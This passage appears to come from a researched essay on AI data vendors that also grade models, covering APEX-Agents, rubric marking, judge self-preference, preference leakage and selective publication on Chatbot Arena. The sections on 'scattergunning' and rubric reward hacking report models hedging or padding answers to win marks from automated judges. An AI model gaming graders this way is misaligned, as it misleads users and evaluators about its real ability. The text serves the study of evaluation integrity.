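Robinson also reports a rise from 52.5% to 58.2% on APEX-1, which involves no tools. The rise is weaker evidence of general skill because APEX-1 is another Mercor test marked with expert rubrics. The model did particularly well in medicine, which the training set did not cover. In Robinson's example, both models chose the right categories of medical test, but only the trained one mentioned details such as which veins to scan. A doctor might well want those details, but they also earn marks under a rubric,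 so the example is consistent with either better medical work or better adaptation to the marking.

Another weakness of the February comparison is that Mercor tested the original and trained models with different agent software, as it disclosed in a footnote. Agent software passes files, tools and messages between a model and its environment. The original GLM-4.7 had to find tools and add them to its working set, while the trained model used a simpler loop. Mercor says the original model's system often improves performance, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of training. But part of the jump in code use, from 19% to 98%, may have occurred because the trained model had the code tool available from the start.

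Agent software can affect scores as much as training does. While preparing the September experiment, Mercor fixed faults such as missing programs and a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. Together with some added prompts, the fixes raised an untrained model's mean score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimated that one pass through the training tasks would have raised it by about as much. A developer whose model has practised with the faulty software would have an advantage unrelated to skill in banking or law.

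The September experiment tested for this more directly. Mercor ran the same 480 tasks in OpenCode, a different program in which models work through code and files, without the office tools used in training. The gains largely remained. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an outside test of command-line work, run with yet another agent program. This is good evidence that the training taught more than how to use one set of tools.

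But the September result was not wholly independent of the test. Mercor first tried several training settings on the smaller model, then used the scores on the 480 benchmark tasks to choose settings for the large run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count a similar practice, choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores, as implicit training on the test task. The best single change raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points, so choosing settings this way is unlikely to explain the whole gain of 11 points.

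None of these experiments included a model trained on equally good legal and financial tasks with different files, tools and rubrics. The outside tests show that some of the improvement was general, but without that comparison it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the form the training tasks share with the test.

### Answers written for the marker

Models can also learn to exploit the way a test is marked. In July 2026, Mercor noticed that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". A banker who did this would leave the client to guess which answer was right, but the rubric checked only whether the correct information was present. A model that gave both the mean-based and the median-based valuation could therefore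 pass where a model that gave only the wrong one would fail.

Mercor removed or withheld the affected scores. In September it released a new version with clearer tasks, an instruction not to hedge, and a judge model that gives no credit for hedged answers. Under the new judge, some older models lost more than 20% on Pass@1. Mercor found and published this flaw itself, but the affected models had already been scoring too high for an unknown period.

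Bennett and colleagues do not link scattergunning to Mercor's training data, and a model could learn it from any training that rewards including correct facts. Still, it makes the earlier experiments harder to interpret. The February model's final answers averaged 1,956 tokens, or pieces of text, while the longest average among the leading models in Vidgen and colleagues' January results was 472, for Claude Opus 4.5. Foody and colleagues argued in February that the trained model was not just scattering information, and noted that GLM-4.7's average was low partly because it often reported only that it could not find the files. They did not measure how much the extra length helped. Mercor also measured the September gains on the original 480 tasks, a week before it released the version that penalises hedging.

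### Which APEX-Agents tasks are public

The dates on Mercor's pages mostly settle whether APEX-Agents is open or private. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 21 December 2025) described a test of 315 tasks, 90 of which Mercor would publish. The post still has blanks where the results and a partner's name should be, so it seems to be an unfinished draft.

Mercor launched the benchmark a month later, on 21 January 2026. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) announced the release of the entire benchmark, which had by then grown to 480 tasks. Anyone who shares their contact details can download it from Mercor's *APEX–Agents* dataset page. Mercor published the 240 tasks of the September version in the same way, on a page titled *APEX-Agents 1.1*, and now gives 240 as the number of tasks in its ranking.

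Both versions of the full benchmark have therefore been public since launch. Mercor states on its rankings page that the full set is private. This matches the December plan, and Mercor may have carried the wording over from it.

Mercor forbids training on either version, but it must rely on developers to comply. The best Pass@1 in January was 24.0%. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2% on the Mercor rankings. Much of that rise must have come from better models, since AI improved greatly over the year. Mercor had also made the tasks clearer, and some developers may have trained on the public tasks or bought similar ones. No one can tell from the scores alone how much each factor contributed.

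### When only some developers buy the practice

A vendor's ranking can mislead when only some developers have bought its training tasks, even if everything a model learns from those tasks is useful. Suppose models A and B can each complete 50 of 100 office tasks in software they know well. On the vendor's test, each fails 15 of those 50 because it misuses a tool, overlooks a folder or gives the answer in the wrong form, so both score 35.

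B's developer then buys the vendor's training tasks. Training on them makes B familiar with the environment, so it now loses only five tasks to unfamiliarity. B also learns skills that let it complete four more tasks in any office. Its score is 54 minus 5, or 49, while A still scores 35.

A company choosing between the two models sees a 14-point gap. If its office uses different software and filing habits from the test's, both models will again lose 15 tasks, and B will complete 39 to A's 35, so only four points of the gap are useful to this company. A company whose office closely resembled the test would get the full 14. If A's developer had bought the same tasks, A would presumably have scored 49 too, and the two would have tied on the test.

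These numbers are invented. Mercor's results with OpenCode suggest that more of the gain may carry over to new software than in this example. But however much of the gain is skill rather than familiarity, the two models would be unequally prepared, and readers could not tell that from the ranking.

Mercor sells training tasks of this kind. Its undated catalogue page, *Off-the-shelf data*, lists 2,620 APEX-Agents training tasks, including 830 in finance, 590 in consulting and 530 in law. Mercor describes its ready-made sets as "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs", but does not say which labs have used which sets. There is no public evidence that these sets account for any particular model's rank on APEX-Agents.

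Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy would be to train A on the same tasks before comparing it with B. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the data are proprietary. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, 1,928 tasks would cost between about $0.4 million and $3.9 million. An outside evaluator also cannot retrain a closed model without the developer's help. Mercor already has the tasks, but it would still need that help.

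In the ARC and HellaSwag experiment, practice on questions from other tests was enough to equalise the models, as long as the format matched. An evaluator might therefore be able to use public tasks of the same kind for practice instead of the vendor's own. It could also keep the questions but change the format, as Mercor did with OpenCode, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Writing new test questions would not solve the problem if the same firm also sells training tasks like them. Mercor offers training sets under many of the same names as the public tests it extends, including 10,000 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.5% on Mercor's extended version of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 83.5% on the original. Developers may have over-prepared for the original, or the new tasks may just be harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores were higher on Mercor's extension than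 on the original. Claude Opus 5 rose from 52.0% to 61.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 44.9% to 70.7% and overtook it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are Mercor customers, and no public evidence links the change in ranking to training data. To test for such a link, an outsider would need to know which developers had bought similar tasks, and when.

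## When the same people or models write the training answers and mark the test

A vendor's ranking could favour its customers even if the questions were new and in a format their models had not been trained on. Where marking an answer takes judgement, the score depends partly on the marker's taste. If the vendor's experts mark the test and also wrote the answers a model was trained on, the model has learned their taste.

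Suppose one vendor's lawyers prefer a memo that opens with the conclusion and lists every caveat, while a competitor's lawyers prefer two pages of argument and only the caveats that matter. Clients might be happy with either. A model trained on the first kind of memo will probably score higher when its memos are marked by lawyers who prefer that kind, even if they don't know which model wrote each memo and no test question has leaked.

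### Evidence from human question writers

The most direct evidence about people comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied three collections of language tasks written by paid online workers. In one of these, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote about a quarter of them. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on questions from most of the writers and tested it on questions from five others. They repeated this with five different groups of writers. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when they split the questions between training and testing at random.

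Separately, to check whether the new writers had written harder questions, the researchers held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved up to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set. BERT's accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three collections, so its earlier errors had come mostly from unfamiliarity with the writer. In the third collection, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, adding the writer's questions made little difference.

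Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training and test questions. Mercor uses one network of experts for both, which makes that separation harder, though it could still assign different people to each. The 2019 result is about people who write questions, not people who mark answers. It also comes from BERT, which is tiny by current standards, so the effect may be much larger or smaller today.

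### The Bansal and Maini experiment

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an article from the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated the problem with two imaginary competing firms that both sell training data and rank models. Language models stood in for the firms' experts, with GPT-4o at one firm and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the other. Bansal and Maini chose these two because their nearly equal ratings on a public chatbot ranking suggested that they were about equally competent.

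Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude as stand-ins for two firms that both supply training data and grade models. Each stand-in answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral, a small open model, on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better response to every prompt. The experiment simulated firms that act in good faith and give their customers no information about the test.

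| Judge model | Votes for the copy trained by GPT-4o | Votes for the copy trained by Claude | Elo ratings of the two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 and 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 and 1040 |

Each judge's votes add up to 803 rather than 805, and the article does not explain the missing two. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The copy trained by GPT-4o was 7 Elo points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did. The votes alone imply gaps of about 5 and 77 points, so the ratings are roughly right.

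Bansal and Maini also calculated a "self-bias" for each judge. They took the votes a judge gave its own student, subtracted the votes the other judge gave that student, and divided by the sum of the two:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.90%

Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.51%

Both percentages come from the same disagreement over 93 votes, although the researchers suggested that the gap between them might reflect differences between the judges. Both judges cast 803 votes, so any extra votes GPT-4o gave one student were votes it did not give the other, which makes the numerator the same in both percentages. GPT-4o's percentage is higher only because its student received fewer votes in total. The figures therefore do not show that GPT-4o was the more biased judge.

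A gap of 93 votes is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which judge was right. If the two copies were equally good, GPT-4o judged fairly and Claude overrated its own student. If Claude's student deserved to win 61% of the time, Claude judged fairly and GPT-4o was biased. Both may have been somewhat biased.

It is also unclear how well a language model represents a firm's experts. One model's preferences are fairly consistent, while the differences among thousands of lawyers and doctors may partly cancel out. But a firm's instructions and quality checks probably push its experts towards a common style. In a note to an illustration, Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale's rankings at the time, though they do not describe a test for it.

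### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the team trained copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The judges then compared the copies on two tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

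Their preference leakage score is the average of two ratios:

½ × [(w₁₁ − w₁₂) / (w₁₁ + w₁₂) + (w₂₂ − w₂₁) / (w₂₂ + w₂₁)]

Here w₁₂ is the share of comparisons that student 1 wins when judge 2 decides, and each judge wrote the training answers for the student with the same number. The ratios are the same as Bansal and Maini's self-bias, so their experiment would score 11.7%. The scores below are averages over the two tests.

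| Pair of judge models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score was 8.6% for a Mistral student on AlpacaEval with the same two judges as Bansal and Maini, reasonably close to their 11.7%. But the effect almost disappeared for two of the six pairs. Llama and GPT-4o may both have judged fairly, or they may have had similar preferences and overrated the same answers. The score can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how far two judges disagree.

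The team therefore asked three people to compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval prompts. Relative to the majority human choice, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to think the judges were biased and did not merely disagree.

Li and colleagues then varied the set-up, using the Mistral students trained by GPT-4o and Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the training models, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related, such as GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4o. The score was 23.6% for students that imitated a judge's written answers, compared with 5.2% for students trained on its choices between pairs of answers. If the same holds for people, demonstrations would pass on more of a vendor's taste than preference judgements do. The score also rose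 steadily with the judge's share of the training data, so a model trained on data from several vendors should pick up less of any one vendor's style.

A more recent study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent effect. The researchers trained two small models on answers about dental hygiene that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. If Claude favours models trained on its own writing, the scores it gave should have risen relative to those GPT-6.1 Sol gave as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. None of the seven measures showed this rise for both models. The design would miss a bias that had already reached its full size at 1,000 examples, and the judges scored each answer separately rather than choosing between two. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the large percentages from 2025 apply to current models.

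### Which kinds of marking leave room for taste

A related problem is self-preference, in which a model favours its own answers. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judge models preferred their own writing and that this preference went along with an ability to recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference under different kinds of marking, and its results suggest where a vendor's preferences could matter most.

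Tests with exact answers leave the least room for biased marking. If a program checks whether a model's answer is 624, the style of the answer has no effect on the mark. The vendor still chooses the questions and can get the answer key wrong. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematics questions, even when a model was the judge.

Running a program against tests is similarly safe, as long as somebody runs it. Pombal and colleagues instead had judge models read code and say whether it would pass each test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it passed if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. This may be partly because the best models' mistakes are harder to spot, but when the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the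 time overall, so these errors were rare, and not every model showed the bias.

Rubrics, which Mercor uses for APEX and Surge uses for GDP.pdf, leave more room for judgement because they include criteria such as "explains the risk clearly". Pombal and colleagues studied grading on HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical conversations, using the majority verdict of five judge models as a reference. After allowing for its general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about four points too many out of 100, which could easily change the order of leading models. A small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 too many, while the Llama models showed no such preference.

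Self-preference was worst when a judge simply chose the better of two answers, at least among the open models tested this way. Rankings built from open preferences, such as Scale's SEAL Showdown, also rely on choices between answers, although there people make the choice, not models.

### When training and testing share a rubric

Experts can also build their taste into a rubric, which then affects the score no matter who does the marking. Scale's own researchers have published some of the best evidence on this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. One judge model marked its answers against rubrics during training, and three leading models from different companies checked the marks afterwards.

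With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the judge's marks for the model rose sharply, but the panel's marks rose much less. Early in the medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. Often a criterion required two things and the judge had credited an answer that met only one. With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. A firm that used the weak judge for both training and its benchmark would have reported much of the rise in that judge's marks as progress.

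Better marking did not fix the rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that on 78.4% of prompts, models comparing the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular points.

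*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar case. Rubric training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor. The loss looked smaller when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. However, judges without a rubric strongly preferred the trained model for creative and other writing.

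Experts at a dual-role firm may leave the same criterion out of both its training and its test rubrics. If they never penalise padding, for example, customers' models will learn to pad their answers and the benchmark will reward the padding. Surge has shown that the rubrics from one of its tests can also serve as training rewards, but there is no public evidence that this kind of overlap has distorted a vendor's ranking.

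### What blind marking by outsiders would reveal

An evaluator could test for shared taste by having an unrelated group mark the same answers with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. Suppose the vendor's markers give a customer's model 70 and another model 60, while the outsiders give them 58 and 55. The outsiders are stricter with both, but the customer's model loses 12 points and the other loses only five, so the vendor's markers favoured the customer's model by seven points relative to the outsiders.

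Comparing the differences matters because a strict marker lowers every score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same idea during training. A constant gap between the scores from the training judge and an unrelated judge may reflect only strictness, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

Hiding who produced each answer from the grader removes one source of bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to score selections instead of written text, so that style could not influence them. The judges showed no self-preference when they did not know who had made each selection. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

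The vendor's own experts cannot solve the problem by marking blind, because written answers keep their style after the names are removed. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge models could not reliably recognise answers from models trained on their output, yet still favoured them. A simple classifier could tell which of three models had produced the writer's training data 82.4% of the time. When the team had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the favouritism score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Instructing a judge to be impartial did not help.

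The outsiders should not have written training data for any of the developers. If they are language models, they should not belong to the same families as the models that helped with training, though this does not guarantee independence. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they share training methods or have seen the same test material. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

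The outside judge must also not be used for any decision before the final evaluation. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one judge model for all training scores and another only for the final evaluation. They did not use the second judge to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

Ideally, the outsiders would mark the answers twice, once with the vendor's rubric and once without. If they disagree with the vendor when using its rubric, the two groups are applying it differently. If they agree with the vendor when using the rubric but reach a different ranking without it, the rubric probably leaves out something they care about. Outsiders have their own tastes too, so the best markers for a legal memo may be people who would have to rely on it.

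Blind marking would not detect leaked questions or practice with the test's format, because both would raise a model's score with either group of markers. A difference between the two groups' scores would not prove that the vendor's data caused it, since a customer's model might have picked up the same style elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the rankings of Scale, Mercor or Surge.

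## How customers and owners can influence a grader

Even if a data vendor marks every answer fairly, it still decides which tasks go into a test, which models to run and which results to publish. Its customers and owners have a stake in all those decisions, and their influence probably depends on how much of the firm's income they provide.

### What developers pay for data and for grading

Data vendors rely on a small number of large buyers. Scale AI had revenue of $870 million in 2024, of which $150 million, or about 17%, came from Google, according to Reuters figures repeated by Verdict. Google planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Makers of foundation models together provided about 91% of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million.

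None of the three main dual-role firms appears to publish what it earns from grading. Anyone can read their rankings for free, so the income must come from private evaluations or from other sales that the rankings attract. The private evaluation business is probably small. If training requests outnumber benchmark requests by 10 or 20 to one, as the start-up employee estimated, and both are priced about the same, benchmarks would bring in 5–9% of that start-up's revenue.

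A firm can publish a ranking for free and still make money from it by selling data. Just below a table of scores on its APEX page, Mercor asks readers, "Want to evaluate models or source training data?" and offers both services from the team behind the benchmark. A developer whose model scored below its competitors can therefore see the result and order training data that might improve the model, all on the same page.

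### Why a firm might want high, low or accurate scores

A firm that sells training data to developers and also grades their models has a reason to give large customers high scores. Developers use good results to promote new models, and a developer unhappy with its scores can buy its data from a competitor. Losing Google would have cost Scale about a sixth of its 2024 revenue.

The firm can also benefit from low scores, because a test that every model fails gives every developer a reason to buy data. This incentive pushes all the scores down together, so it need not change the models' ranking, but it may affect which subjects the firm tests. A vendor that works with thousands of accountants gains more from exposing weak accounting than weak poetry, regardless of which matters more to users. The firm also has a commercial reason to release a harder test once scores get high, as they have on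 APEX-Agents, where Mercor's page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. There is a scientific reason to do so as well, because a test that models nearly always pass no longer distinguishes between them.

The firm also needs people to believe its rankings, and its customers compete with one another. If Mercor unfairly moved OpenAI up a place, it would move Anthropic or Google down, and all three are among its top customers. Scale published unflattering GSM1k results for Microsoft's Phi models, which is consistent with this need for credibility.

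Competition between customers does little to protect a developer that buys nothing from the grading firm, because the firm could favour all its customers over that developer without upsetting any of them. The most plausible commercial bias is therefore a small advantage for customers as a group, which is harder to notice than a suspicious win for one customer.

### Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale

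In June 2025, Meta, one of Scale's customers, bought a 49% non-voting stake in the company for around $15 billion in cash, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Other reports put the price at $14.3 billion or $14.1 billion. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to work on superintelligence at Meta, and a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to follow. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

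Meta's stake in Scale is non-voting, but Meta has other kinds of influence. It is also a large customer, and said when it invested that it would deepen its work with Scale on training data. Scale's former chief executive now works at Meta. But Meta would lose money on its investment if customers or readers stopped trusting Scale.

Some customers reacted within days to Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale. Google planned to cut ties with Scale and had already spoken to several of Scale's competitors, according to a Reuters report carried in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). heise online's *After Meta entry* noted that Microsoft was considering a similar move. OpenAI's departure is weak evidence of a reaction to Meta. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had started before Meta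 bought the stake and that Scale had met only a small fraction of its data needs.

In a 1 July interview quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege tried to reassure the remaining customers, saying that Meta had no "preferential access" and that Scale would support it like any other customer. Meta had been a customer since 2019. Outsiders cannot check these assurances because they concern Scale's internal systems and contracts.

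These events show how quickly large customers can punish a vendor they no longer consider neutral. Google's planned spending for 2025 equaled 23% of Scale's revenue the year before. But according to Storyboard18, the customers worried that Scale might expose their research priorities and plans to a competitor. An order for 5,000 tasks in tax law, for example, reveals something about what a developer wants its next model to do. Meta's decision to end its work with Mercor after the data breach also followed a security review.

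Customers who leave a vendor over confidentiality put pressure on it to protect customers' plans, but much less pressure on it to rank models fairly. A developer might be happy to stay with a vendor whose rankings favoured its models. The businesses, investors and officials who rely on the rankings often buy no data from the vendor, so they can't influence it by withdrawing orders. Departures may even make the vendor less independent, because a firm that loses Google as a customer depends more on its remaining customers, including its part-owner.

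There is no public evidence that Meta has asked Scale to change a ranking. The positions of Meta's models on Scale's benchmarks are not enough to determine whether it has without a comparison with other tests.

### Changing a ranking without changing a grade

A firm can change which model ranks first by changing the mix of tasks. Suppose model A passes 70% of finance tasks and 40% of legal tasks, while model B passes 50% and 62%. On a test split evenly between the two subjects, B wins by 56% to 55%. If finance makes up 60% of the test, A wins by 58% to 54.8%. Both mixes are defensible, and the firm grades every answer correctly in both cases. A firm that knew the models' strengths in advance could choose the mix that suited its customer.

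The date on which a grader updates its ranking matters because the lead can change within days. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead on 21 November. If a firm had updated its ranking on 20 November and then waited a month to update it again, OpenAI would have stayed in first place for that month.

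The firm also chooses which version of each model to test. It could add a customer's new model on the day of release while leaving a competitor's old one in the table for weeks, or let one model use more computing power on its answers than another. Mercor prints each model's effort setting beside its name, so readers can at least see which setting Mercor used.

Choosing which results to publish can inflate a score even when the firm measures everything correctly. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model and the firm publishes only the highest score. Each score is the model's true score plus some random error, which we assume follows a normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard deviations, the chance that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. The average size of the largest error is then

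E = ∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the integral runs over all values of x. The best of the ten will therefore score about 1.54 standard deviations above their true level on average. If the true score is 50 and the standard deviation is 3 points, the published score will average about 54.6. A competitor with a true score of 52 that enters once will usually lose to this weaker model. Even the best of two entries gains 0.56 standard deviations, or 1.7 points.

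Some benchmarks are easier to exploit in this way than others. Scale's first-exposure rule normally prevents repeated attempts, though it may not stop a developer from testing ten versions at once. Mercor has published its APEX-Agents tasks, so a developer can test as many versions as it likes on its own computers and release the one that scores highest. If Mercor runs that version itself, lucky runs will tend to average out, but the version may still suit those particular tasks by chance.

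### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the ranking, turns these votes into scores similar to Elo ratings. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project rather than a data business, so any favouritism there would need an explanation other than the sale of training data.

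Singh and colleagues studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers could test several versions privately and publish a score only for the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the first three months of 2025, just before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models the Arena ranks, and the researchers disclosed this in the paper.

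The team entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena, to see how much a second attempt could help. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The team also simulated larger numbers of entries, but the paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. More versions should produce a larger gain, so the two figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

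LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. It calculated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that the two identical copies had scores within the margin of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for.

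The disagreement about the size of the gain is mostly about how much the versions' scores vary. Dividing a claimed gain by the best version's expected advantage, measured in standard deviations, gives the standard deviation of scores that the claim implies.

| Claim | Versions tested | Gain in points | Expected advantage in standard deviations | Implied standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
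| Singh and colleagues, one passage | 10 | about 100 | 1.54 | about 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, another passage | 20 | about 50 | 1.87 | about 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | about 11 | 2.25 | about 5 |

The identical copies' scores allow a rough check on the effect of luck. They had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if these are the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so chance can explain the observed gap of 17, as LMArena argued. But a developer can exploit luck by keeping only its best score. The best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. Luck alone would not produce a 100-point gain, but it could move a model up several places.

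A developer can gain more when the versions really differ, because it can find out which one voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers identify their best models. But the version voters like best may not be the most useful elsewhere. Surge AI claims that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically for the Arena, and that this version answered even a request for the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge also checked 500 of the Arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. However, Surge sells expert judgement, so it has a commercial interest in making the public's votes look unreliable.

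Developers can also use private tests to collect data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of people, so the result does not show how much the model would have gained on the Arena itself.

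The two sides also disagree about whether large developers got special treatment. LMArena says that large developers submit more models because they build more, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. It shows the best models to visitors more often to make the site more enjoyable. Singh and colleagues found that some OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the figure for the small developer Reka never exceeded 3.3%. They suspect that the imbalance grew out of a series of concessions to large developers. A ranking can apparently come to favour big companies without anyone intending it, and a firm that also sells training data to those companies is under added pressure to favour them.

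In response, LMArena planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label. Even so, the new votes should remove most of the luck from the score over time. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks gets no new evidence of this kind, so a lucky score can stay in the table until the firm tests the model again, preferably on new questions.

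### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

Developers can also influence what an evaluator publishes by controlling access to their models and offices. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised editorial freedom to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In private negotiations that autumn, both companies sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

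The companies said they were concerned about trade secrets, because an evaluator could learn how one company trains its models and take that knowledge to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect can also be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

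Both companies disputed parts of this account or added to it, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers if the cuts were large. Reuters' two sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

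On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had been given access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic does pay another embedded evaluator, Accenture, though the company said that pooled or government funding would be better.

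METR took no payment from Anthropic for its next report but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate had a wide margin of uncertainty.

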